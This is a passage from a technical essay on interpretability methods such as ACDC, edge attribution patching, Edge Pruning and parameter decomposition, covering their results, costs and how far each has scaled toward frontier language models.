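
| Task | KL test, corrupted prompts | Task's own measure, corrupted prompts | KL test, zeros instead of corrupted values |
|---|---|---|---|
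| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| John and Mary | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The 68-edge result came from the Greater-Than task with the task's own measure, a combination that does no better than chance across thresholds. The run succeeded at the reported threshold, but someone without a circuit found by hand to compare against would not have known which threshold to trust.

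Corrupted prompts worked better than zeros in all three language tasks, but zeros worked better on two toy models that researchers had built from known programs. ACDC recovered both programs perfectly with zeros, but scored 0.68 on one and 0.20 on the other with corrupted prompts. The toy models were the only cases in which the right circuit was known for certain, and the settings that worked for them were the wrong ones for GPT-2 Small.

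The order of the tests can matter too. In a two-layer model that repeats earlier sequences, ACDC did better when it went through the heads in each layer from the lowest number to the highest, although the numbering is arbitrary.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can change which ones it keeps. Suppose a later part of the network switches on if either of two heads is active, and both are active on the clean prompt. Removing the first head's edge changes nothing, because the second head still switches the part on, so ACDC drops that edge. Removing the second head's edge then switches the part off, so ACDC keeps it. In the reverse order, ACDC would have kept the first head's edge instead. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model like this, and ACDC found only one of the two heads. GPT-2 Small has similar redundancy in its backup heads, which take over when other heads fail.

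### Why it is slow

ACDC has to test every edge, and the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*). GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has eight times as many heads and MLP blocks as GPT-2 Small, but 69 times as many edges: 2,235,025 compared with 32,491 (Wu and Barez, 2026, *Query Circuits*). Each test also takes longer in a larger model.

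ACDC took eight minutes to run on a simplified graph of GPT-2 Small, using an A100, a common data-centre GPU. Some runs on the detailed graph took hours. Wu and Barez report that ACDC took about five hours to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large. Attribution patching, the method that largely replaced ACDC, took under 10 seconds.

ACDC as published has to run its tests one after another, because the result of each test depends on which edges the algorithm has already removed. This limits how much adding GPUs can speed it up.

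ACDC remains usable on models somewhat larger than GPT-2 Small. For *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran it on five models from the open Pythia family, the largest with 1.4 billion weights. The whole procedure took about 736 GPU-hours. They used a later implementation because the original code did not work properly on Pythia in their early tests.

### Faster ways to choose the edges

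Edge attribution patching (EAP) appeared in October 2023, six months after ACDC, in a paper called *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Arthur Conmy, the lead author of the ACDC paper, was one of its three authors. EAP estimates the effect of removing an edge without removing it:

change in the metric ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the metric)

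The gradient is the slope of the metric with respect to the activation that the edge carries. Scoring all the edges takes only one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP uses a first-order approximation, which assumes that the slope is constant between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose the metric equals the activation x up to a limit of 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, removing the edge lowers the metric by 1. But the slope at x = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG, a refinement, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Here the average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in x of −3 gives the correct effect of −1.

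Averaging doesn't help when edges matter only in combination. Either of the two heads can switch a part on, so removing just one has no effect, and a method that scores edges separately may discard both. Conmy and colleagues tried a method closely related to attribution patching on their toy model, and it found neither head.

These estimates agree with real patching more closely in some comparisons than in others. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes EAP's circuits as close to ACDC's when both are judged against a circuit found by hand. Bayat Makou and colleagues found much weaker agreement when they compared EAP-IG directly with ACDC, using circuits of equal size for a word-copying task. Overlap in the table is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one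 of them.

| Pythia model | Accuracy of ACDC circuits | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuits | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 42% | 24% | 0.60 |
| 160 million | 92% | 15% | 0.42 |
| 410 million | 96% | 9% | 0.32 |
| 1 billion | 93% | 6% | 0.36 |
| 1.4 billion | 88% | 2% | 0.28 |

One likely reason is that the highest-scoring edges may not form a working path. However, a 2025 benchmark had rated EAP-IG the most effective method available, which is why Wu and Barez chose it. The two results are compatible if EAP-IG needs larger circuits to work well. To recover half of the model's accuracy, it needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC had kept.

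Edge Pruning, published in 2024, avoids both testing edges one at a time and scoring them separately. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of clean and corrupted activation, then adjusts all the numbers together by gradient descent. The training rewards predictions close to the full model's and enforces a target for how many edges to remove. The work can be split across several GPUs, and its developers applied it to CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code with about 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 Small.

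Gu and colleagues timed these methods on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small. EAP took 4 seconds and Edge Pruning took 2,921. EAP's circuit performed slightly worse and missed some of the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. Using EAP to discard the least promising edges before running Edge Pruning cut the time to 1,579 seconds and kept those heads. In tests by Haider and colleagues, EAP's circuits got 97% of Greater-Than prompts right but none of the John and Mary prompts, so EAP seems to be as sensitive to its settings as ACDC.

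Haider and colleagues removed nodes instead of edges. There are far fewer nodes than edges, so they could remove nodes as small as single neurons and run their method on Llama 3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, using one 40-gigabyte GPU.

Wu and Barez changed the task. They looked for the circuit behind the answer to one particular prompt, and scored it by

1 − |full model − circuit| / |full model − corrupted prompt|

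where each term stands for performance on that prompt and any negative score counts as zero. EAP-IG did poorly on single prompts, so they also ran it on nine paraphrases and kept the best of the ten circuits. For multiple-choice questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in a one-billion-weight Llama model scored about 0.6. In an eight-billion-weight version, 0.3% of the edges scored 0.4. Picking the best of ten flatters the result somewhat, but the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits were at least ten times as large.

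### A circuit study of Chinchilla by hand

Researchers could study a circuit in a large model without any of these methods. In July 2023, three months after ACDC, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a manual study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 Small. Chinchilla was a little below the frontier, like the model on which Anthropic tested influence functions a month later.

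Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla chooses the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They used activation patching and related techniques to find a small group of attention heads and MLP blocks that strongly affect the final choice. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and raise its logit.

Analyzing Chinchilla was practical at the level of whole heads and MLP blocks. The model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so it has 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, but nearly 40 million connections between them if we count them as for GPT-2. Even if each test ran as fast as in GPT-2 Large, ACDC would need about ten days for one prompt.

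The heads were harder to explain than to locate. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the heads' queries, keys and values to three dimensions each with little loss on ordinary questions labelled A to D. The queries and keys seemed partly to represent a position in a list, such as "second item". But when the researchers replaced the labels with random letters, this explained only part of what the heads did. They also concentrated on the last stage of the process and did not explain how Chinchilla determines which answer is right.

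The researchers were already struggling to explain what the parts on their simpler map were doing. ACDC could have mapped the connections faster and in more detail, but that would not have filled these gaps.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

ACDC's dependence on order suggests that it could return different circuits for the same behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much such circuits can differ. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the sixth. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They obtained 75 circuits, using three fresh samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

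In the 1.4-billion-weight model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. But across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on another sample's prompts was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own sample's prompts.

ACDC also found different circuits for rare and common words, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model handles them by different mechanisms. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added those that ACDC had chosen for only one. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly in that condition, but in the largest model they helped 97% as much in the others.

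The tests might have been too weak to detect specialisation. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, and confirmed by ablation that each rule relied on different parts of the model. In these transformers, the same procedure did find circuits that differed in both structure and function.

A common way of testing circuits had helped to hide the problem by keeping every outgoing edge of any part in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In the largest model, this added 85 percentage points to the accuracy of the edges shared by all conditions, so a fragment of a circuit looked almost complete.

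Running ACDC several times and keeping the edges that most runs select gives a more stable result. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions did nearly as well as a full circuit in every model but the smallest. But repeated runs make an already slow method several times slower. They also show only which edges ACDC tends to choose, and don't rule out other routes through the model.

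The evidence covers two tasks, copying and a smaller test of subject–verb agreement, in models far below the frontier. Repeated runs produced much more similar circuits in the smallest model, where 68% to 73% of edges appeared in all three circuits. Five models are too few to establish a trend with model size, but the results give no reason to expect a unique circuit in a frontier model.

### Replacement as a kind of non-arrival

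No one appears to have published a run of ACDC on a frontier model, and there is little reason to try now because faster methods do the same job. Anthropic has also traced circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by building attribution graphs. Researchers still pursue ACDC's goal with other techniques, whereas Redwood stopped trying to explain models in the way causal scrubbing required.

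The change had drawbacks. ACDC alters a connection in the model and measures the effect, whereas attribution patching only estimates it. Wu and Barez also object that the transcoders and similar components behind attribution graphs often fail to reproduce the original activations. Each graph covers a single prompt, while ACDC looks for connections that matter across many. A developer who wants to claim that a model always handles a certain kind of request in the same way needs evidence from many prompts.

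But ACDC supplied only part of that evidence. Its circuits covered many prompts, but they were not unique, and someone still had to work out what their heads and MLP blocks did. Attribution graphs at least use features with recognisable meanings, though Bayat Makou and colleagues say it is still an open question whether circuits made of features are any closer to unique. In giving up ACDC, researchers mainly lost a more direct measurement, and they could recover much of it by using a fast method to select a few thousand edges and then patching those one by one.

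A list of lags should record that ACDC was replaced, as well as that it has not arrived. Its waiting time since October 2023 is weak evidence of how hard it is to scale, because few people have had a reason to scale it. Counting the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku as its arrival would give a lag of 23 months, but those graphs grew out of transcoders, so the list would count one success twice. Edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning belong more clearly to ACDC's line of methods, since they share its idea of replacing clean activations with corrupted ones edge by edge. The largest model mentioned here for that line is CodeLlama-13B, which was never near the frontier, so the line has not arrived either after about three and a half years.

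## Parameter decomposition, which splits weights into mechanisms

ACDC looks for circuits among attention heads and MLP blocks, which are units set by the network's architecture. These may be the wrong units, since a head can do several jobs or share a job with other heads. Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the weights. It writes the weights as a sum of parts and trains the parts so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. If this works, each part should belong to one mechanism, a separate piece of computation that the network has learned.

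The first version of parameter decomposition appeared in January 2025 and worked only on toy models. Fifteen months later, researchers had decomposed a whole language model, though a very small one.

### Four requirements for the parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
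3. Removing the unneeded parts, in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

The first requirement, that the parts add up to the original weights, separates this approach from SAEs and transcoders. Those methods train a new network to replace a piece of the original, and the new network may compute its output differently. In parameter decomposition, any subset of the parts gives a network with the original architecture.

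The weights of a transformer come in rectangular tables called matrices. Recent versions of the method write each matrix W as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each u and each v is a list of numbers. The product uvᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ × vⱼ. If u is (2, 1) and v is (1, 3), for example, the table has the rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix, and no matrix is simpler except one full of zeros.

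A rank-one part multiplies each entry of an input x by the matching entry of v, adds the products, and multiplies u by the sum. With x = (1, 1), the sum is 1 + 3 = 4 and the output is 4 × (2, 1) = (8, 4). The input therefore affects the output only through its weighted sum with v, and the output is always a multiple of u.

A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations that the network packs together in superposition. If the parts don't add up exactly to W, the difference goes into a leftover part, which the method always treats as unneeded.

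A mechanism may use several matrices, but each rank-one part belongs to only one, so Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to group parts that tend to matter at the same time. They rarely used it in practice because the individual parts were usually interpretable on their own.

### Why the combination matters

The third requirement is the hardest to satisfy, but without it, a decomposition can meet the others and still explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a lookup table. It has one part for each training example, which gives the right output on that example and is declared necessary only there. A leftover part then makes the total equal the original weights.

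A network with one weight is enough to see the problem. Suppose it multiplies its input by 3, and the training data contain two inputs. The lookup table has a part of 3 for the first input, a part of 3 for the second, and a leftover part of −3. The parts add up to 3, each is as simple as it could be, and each input needs only one. This is what happens on the first input, where the correct weight is 3:

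| Parts kept | Total weight |
|---|---|
| First input's part only | 3 |
| All three parts | 3 |
| First input's part and second input's part | 6 |
| First input's part and the leftover | 0 |

Removing both of the supposedly unneeded parts is harmless, but removing only one makes the output wrong. A method that tested only the first row would not rule out the lookup table. Testing every row rules it out and leaves the correct decomposition, a single part of 3 that is needed for both inputs.

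The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the network's output on one prompt and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Researchers could then go from explaining single prompts to explaining a kind of behaviour and, in principle, the whole network. Attribution graphs each cover one prompt, and there is no guarantee that they can be combined in this way.

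To enforce the requirement, the method trains a helper network alongside the parts. For every part and every token, the helper predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always has a mask of 1 and is unchanged, while a part with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, so it may be removed, shrunk or left unchanged. Training penalises the KL divergence between the predictions of the masked network and those of the original. It also penalises high values of g, since otherwise the helper could avoid all errors by setting g = 1 for every part.

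Training can test only some of the infinitely many choices of r, and the versions of the method differ most in how they choose which ones to test.

### From APD to SPD

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. APD used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered on an input, kept the k most important parts and trained them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) listed three faults in APD. First, every part took up as much memory as the whole network. Second, the researcher had to choose k in advance, and APD found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. Third, gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part, which is also the weakness of attribution patching.

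Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), came out in June 2025. It introduced the rank-one parts, which greatly reduced the memory problem. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one part of it needs only 3,840 numbers. SPD also replaced the gradients and the fixed k with learned importances, which it tested by choosing r at random.

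SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models used to study APD. It also succeeded on two harder models that were almost unmanageable with APD: a deeper network, and a superposition model with an extra matrix that passes values on unchanged. These two were only slightly larger than the earlier models, and Bushnaq and colleagues expected that language models would require more stable training.

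In November 2025 other researchers applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, the first step beyond toy models. They decomposed only one layer, and nobody measured how well the decomposition worked when the removed components were chosen to do as much damage as possible.

### Adversarial ablation

When Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on language models, they found decompositions that did well when supposedly unneeded parts were removed at random. But removing certain sets of those parts made the network predict worse than chance.

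Random testing can miss such sets because the effects of many parts tend to cancel. Suppose a network has 100 unneeded parts, of which 50 each raise a certain token's logit by 0.1 and 50 each lower it by 0.1, so that together they have no effect. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.3. Removing exactly the 50 parts that lower the logit raises it by 5, but a random search would practically never find that combination.

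Bushnaq and colleagues' new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), looks for such combinations deliberately. An optimiser adjusts r to make the masked network's predictions as bad as possible, while training adjusts the parts and importances to make those predictions good. Restarting this search for every batch of text would be slow, so the optimiser carries its masks over from one batch to the next and improves them in three steps each time. VPD also keeps the random tests, because a decomposition trained only on the worst cases might do badly on ordinary ones.

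VPD also changes how the method measures simplicity. Some rank-one parts had turned out to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input matched v and the other when it matched the opposite of v. Splitting such a part in two doesn't reduce the number of parts needed on any input, so the earlier penalties gave training no reason to do it. VPD adds a penalty that grows a little faster than the number of tokens on which a part matters, roughly

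n × log₂(1 + n)

for a part that matters on n tokens. One part that matters on 500 tokens costs about 4,480, while two that each matter on 250 cost about 3,990 together, so splitting pays.

### A whole language model with 67 million weights

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported using VPD to decompose a four-layer transformer they had trained on ordinary text. The model has 67 million weights, about half as many as GPT-2 Small. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP blocks, but not the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

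The decomposition started with 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 ended up in use. An average token needed 205 of the parts in use, or 2.1%. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept every part except the leftovers, the model's loss on new text was 2.72, almost the same as the original's 2.71. Randomly removing unneeded parts raised the loss to 2.84. Removing all the unneeded parts raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how important a part had to be to count as needed.

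These small increases in loss correspond to a large share of the model's training. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, and 3.02 after 8%. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features that, when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, raised the loss to the level GPT-4 had reached after 10% of its training. The comparison is rough, because Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the weights of every layer, but in a far smaller model.

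The amount of computing required is harder to judge. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model itself. But the helper network that predicts the importances is a transformer with around 540 million weights, estimated from its stated dimensions. That is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger helper, but they don't know how fast it would have to grow. They also expect that using VPD on a new model would require adjusting about six settings, three of them extensively.

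### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder on the same model, one that replaces each MLP block separately and one whose features can write to several later layers. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured how much the loss rose. When each method used its standard training, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder for a given number of active parts or features. This held for all three ways of counting what was active.

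Part of that advantage came from the training objective. VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each block's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD no longer had a clear lead.

When several transcoders are trained and tested on final predictions, each can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. The table shows the rise in loss for transcoders that replace single blocks.

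| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder tested under the conditions it was trained for can do better than VPD, but it does far worse in the other test. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders partly learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each block does. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer VPD for studying how a network works. Transcoders would be better for someone who only wants a compact replacement that makes the same predictions.

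VPD also did better on feature splitting, where larger dictionaries break one broad feature into several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times as many parts, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The VPD figures are lower than the 9,972 reported earlier because they counted differently here.

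The parts were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided that very small importances counted as zero. To measure this, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several excerpts on which a part was active and one on which it was inactive, then asked the model to pick out the inactive one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

VPD was clearly less consistent between runs than ordinary single-block transcoders. If the parts are real mechanisms, one might expect every run to find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from several random starting points and matched each part in one run with the most similar part in another. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was about 0.5 for both the reading and the writing directions, compared with 0.13 before any training. The transcoders scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues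 suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that consistency matters less than faithfulness. That may be right, but because of this inconsistency, which ACDC's circuits also had, a part found in one run shouldn't be called the network's own mechanism without further evidence.

### Attention that several heads share

Wang and colleagues' account of the John and Mary sentences, and most circuit studies since, treat the attention head as the basic unit. VPD splits the matrices of a whole attention block, so a part can extend across all of its heads. In the second layer of the four-layer model, 15 parts make up the matrix that computes queries and 48 make up the one that computes keys. In each head, the attention score, which measures how well a query matches a key, is a sum over all 720 pairs of a query part and a key part:

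score = sum of (strength of query part) × (match between the two parts) × (strength of key part)

The strengths depend on the text. The match depends on the head and on how far apart the two tokens are.

One pair, a query part and a key part, accounts for attention to recent tokens. The query part matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%, and they match best when the tokens are close together. This layer has a head that would ordinarily count as its "previous token head", but the pair works in other heads too, so a researcher who studied only that head would miss part of the mechanism. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query parts had no noticeable effect on that attention.

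Another query part is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems". It usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because otherwise no key matches it. In "she is", for example, the part is active but removing it changes little. The detector is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

A study of bracket prediction shows how much an explanation can depend on the kind of ablation. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 54.7%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that would still predict ">". When they removed everything else, 14 parts were enough. Those 14 failed completely when an adversary could choose which of the other parts to put back. The graph that still worked against an adversary was far more intricate. For the related prediction of ">" straight after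 "u", the graph that passed this test had 162 parts.

The simple test also wrongly suggested that the second layer's attention didn't matter. Removing the attention output parts that the study had identified there cut the model's probability for ">" from 54.7% to 1.5%, but removing the same parts from a version of the graph that kept only what was needed left the probability at almost 100%.

### Editing one part by hand

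If a part is a mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a part in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and on little else. They kept what the part reads and replaced what it writes with the direction for the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

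They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard way of changing a model's behaviour by training a small addition to one of its matrices. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

The hand edit was worse than ordinary training with enough examples. It could still be useful where labelled examples are hard to get, or where someone needs to know exactly what changed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked an easy case, in which a few parts of the model were devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

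### How well the decomposition resists an adversary

VPD trains its parts to withstand adversarial ablation, but a stronger adversary still breaks the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running an optimiser from scratch for up to 320 steps to search for harmful ways to remove unneeded parts.

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
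| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked network does much worse than that, even though the adversary changed only parts that were supposed to be unneeded.

A decomposition could be right about every mechanism and still not fully resist an adversary. In a network with superposition, every inactive mechanism adds a little noise. The noise normally cancels, but an adversary can keep the noise that pushes one way and remove the rest, as in the example with 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore made the adversary use the same removals on a batch of 128 texts. Because noise differs from text to text, an adversary that can't adapt to each one should have to rely on systematic faults in the decomposition.

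That precaution makes the failure at 160 steps harder to dismiss as noise. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better resistance is achievable, and they are unsure whether the present decomposition is good enough for combining explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model. They haven't settled how much resistance is enough, but as a practical standard they suggest that the decomposition should survive any removal someone would realistically make while studying or editing the model.

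This would be adequate for editing emoticons, but it is less adequate for supporting a safety claim, such as the claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users. Such a claim depends on the parts that the method classifies as irrelevant.

### Parts that matter on few tokens

One objection to parameter decomposition is that it assumes the structure it is meant to find. VPD favors decompositions in which each token needs few parts, and it penalizes parts that matter on many tokens. If much of a network's computation is always active, or is spread across thousands of tiny contributions, the method could split that computation into artificial pieces or label it unneeded.

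Bushnaq and colleagues reply that any decomposition has to assume something like this, because a network that used all its mechanisms equally on every input would have no separable parts to find. This is a fair reason to look for such parts, but it doesn't show that language models have them. They concede in a footnote that readers must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks beyond toy scale.

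The penalty discourages parts that are always needed but doesn't forbid them, and VPD found several. The pair of parts behind attention to recent tokens, for example, matters almost everywhere. In the bracket study, one output part in the last layer behaved like a constant setting that many later parts relied on, and removing it essentially destroyed the prediction.

The worry about tiny contributions is harder to answer. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that inactive mechanisms contribute somewhat to the output, so a description that leaves them out is only mostly faithful. They propose replacing the nearly yes-or-no importances with a sliding scale, so readers could choose between a short, rough account and a long, accurate one. The results against the stronger adversaries are what one would expect if the parts labelled unneeded together contributed a lot to the output, but an imperfectly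 trained decomposition would produce the same pattern.

### ASPD and larger models

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai reported results on larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features*, using a method called activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). They argued that VPD has trouble with deep networks because it learns mainly from the final predictions. That signal has to pass back through all the later layers to reach a matrix in an early layer. ASPD instead trains each matrix's parts to reproduce that matrix's output.

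It also ties each part to a feature. An encoder like that of an SAE picks out a few active features in the residual stream, 32 per token on average, and feature c switches part c on. The method then approximates the matrix's output y for an input x as

y ≈ sum over the active features c of (v_c · x) u_c

Training penalises both errors in y and errors in rebuilding the residual stream from the features. The second penalty is meant to give every part a recognisable meaning.

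Cao and colleagues tested one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B (an open Google model with about 2 billion weights) and Qwen-3-8B (an open Alibaba model with about 8 billion). They used the intruder test with four genuine excerpts and one intruder, so guessing would again score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, adapted to a single matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
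| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's own output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD scored at or near chance on the two larger models. In Gemma-2-2B, its parts also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether deleting parts from the weights could change one chosen feature of the matrix's output without disturbing others. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting the ASPD parts that most affected the feature was 6.7 times as selective as deleting random ones. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

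Cao and colleagues ran the VPD baseline themselves, so these comparisons warrant some caution. They gave VPD's penalties the same weights in all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues describe the penalty on importance as one of the most sensitive settings and often retune it for a new model. Cao and colleagues noticed that this penalty tended to be too weak or too strong, so they added an automatic correction to the version in the last row of the table, but left it out of standard VPD to stay close to the original. They report that adding it to standard VPD does not change their conclusions, and that ignoring very small importances does not make VPD work on the larger models. So there is good evidence that VPD does not work on larger models without further effort, but weaker evidence that its developers couldn't make it work.

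ASPD can also decompose many matrices together. Cao and colleagues used it to split all 72 matrices in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 parts, then returned to the John and Mary sentences. Without using the known circuit, ASPD found parts that respond to repeated names and feed into one of the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. Deleting one query part and one key part from that head largely suppressed this attention pattern. Other parts were broader than the mechanisms Cao and colleagues sought. For example, one responded to any token that follows a name, whereas the circuit depends on identifying the token that followed "John".

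### Whether ASPD scales the same method

ASPD keeps the rank-one parts and the rule that few are active on a token. It reaches larger models partly by dropping the requirements that the parts add up to the weights and that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements as extra training penalties. The penalties had mixed effects on VPD and mostly worsened the adapted transcoder's results, so they were left out of ASPD.

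The intruder test cannot show what was lost by dropping the requirements, because a part can be active on an easily recognised kind of text and still have little to do with how the network computes its output. The requirements were there to exclude such parts, including those in a lookup table. ASPD still has some protection against them, since it uses the same parts for many tokens and the deletion experiments show that the parts affect the real weights. But good results on chosen deletions are weaker evidence than good results after a search for deletions that cause failures. Cao and colleagues could run such a search by letting an adversary choose which inactive parts to delete, as Bushnaq and colleagues did.

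ASPD is also closely related to transcoders. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula, and conclude that it is a parameter decomposition method. If transcoders do count, parameter decomposition would have reached a commercial model before SPD existed. Transcoders came out seven months before APD and led to Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This line of methods is better defined by the idea that set APD, SPD and VPD apart, which is to split the weights themselves into parts and test which parts the network can do without. By that definition, ASPD takes on the same task but keeps only half of the idea. The choice of definition doesn't affect the count for now, because Qwen-3-8B is far from the frontier. It would if someone ran ASPD on a frontier model next year, so anyone keeping a list of lags should decide beforehand whether ASPD belongs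 to the line.

| Version | Date | Largest model decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| APD | January 2025 | toy models |
| SPD | June 2025 | slightly larger toy models |
| SPD, applied by others | November 2025 | one layer of GPT-2 Small, 124 million weights |
| VPD | April 2026 | all layers of a 67-million-weight model |
| ASPD | September 2026 | one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, all layers of GPT-2 Small |

The last column mixes two kinds of progress. Decomposing one matrix of a large model shows that the training works at that width, while explaining a model's behaviour would also require showing that the parts work together, as decomposing every layer of a small model does. Even a frontier model with only one trillion weights would be about 15,000 times the size of the model that VPD decomposed in full. Parameter decomposition is a non-arrival, with a right-censored lag of a little under two years since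 APD. That is too short to show by itself whether the method has stalled.

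## Other methods that have stayed with small models

Causal scrubbing, ACDC and parameter decomposition are the best-known methods that have not reached frontier models, but there are others. Anyone adding cases should first state the rules for including them, because a flexible choice of cases can produce almost any answer. Someone could make scaling look hard by listing every abandoned experiment, or easy by dismissing each one as a mere exercise.

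Each of the four methods described here has a name, so others can search for later uses of it. Its developers demonstrated it publicly on at least one network and hoped it would help explain real language models, which excludes techniques meant only for toy models. Nobody seems to have published an application of it to a frontier model. Other methods may also qualify.

| Method | First published | Largest model in the original work | Age in November 2026 |
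|---|---|---|---|
| Path expansion | December 2021 | two layers, no MLP blocks | 59 months |
| Local Interaction Basis | May 2024 | GPT-2 Small | 30 months |
| Compact proofs | June 2024 | one layer, about 8,000 weights | 29 months |
| Weight-sparse transformers | November 2025 | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 12 months |

### Path expansion

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) rewrote small transformers as sums of separate paths from input to output. Most of the mathematics was already known, but the paper used it to read a model's behaviour directly from its weights.

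The method works because each layer only adds to the residual stream. In a model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, the layers combine like brackets in school algebra:

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

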